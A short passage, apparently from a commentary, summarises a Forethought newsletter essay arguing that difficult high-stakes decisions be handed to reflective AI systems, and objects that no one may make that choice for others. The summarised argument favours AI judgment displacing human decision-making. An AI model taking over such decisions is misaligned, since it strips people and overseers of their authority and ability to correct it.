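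An essay in Forethought's newsletter goes further, arguing for handing difficult, high-stakes decisions to philosophically reflective AI systems because they would be more likely to get important moral questions right. It responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the likely course of events without a handoff would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. That may be a good reason for people to choose such a handoff, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to make that choice for them.
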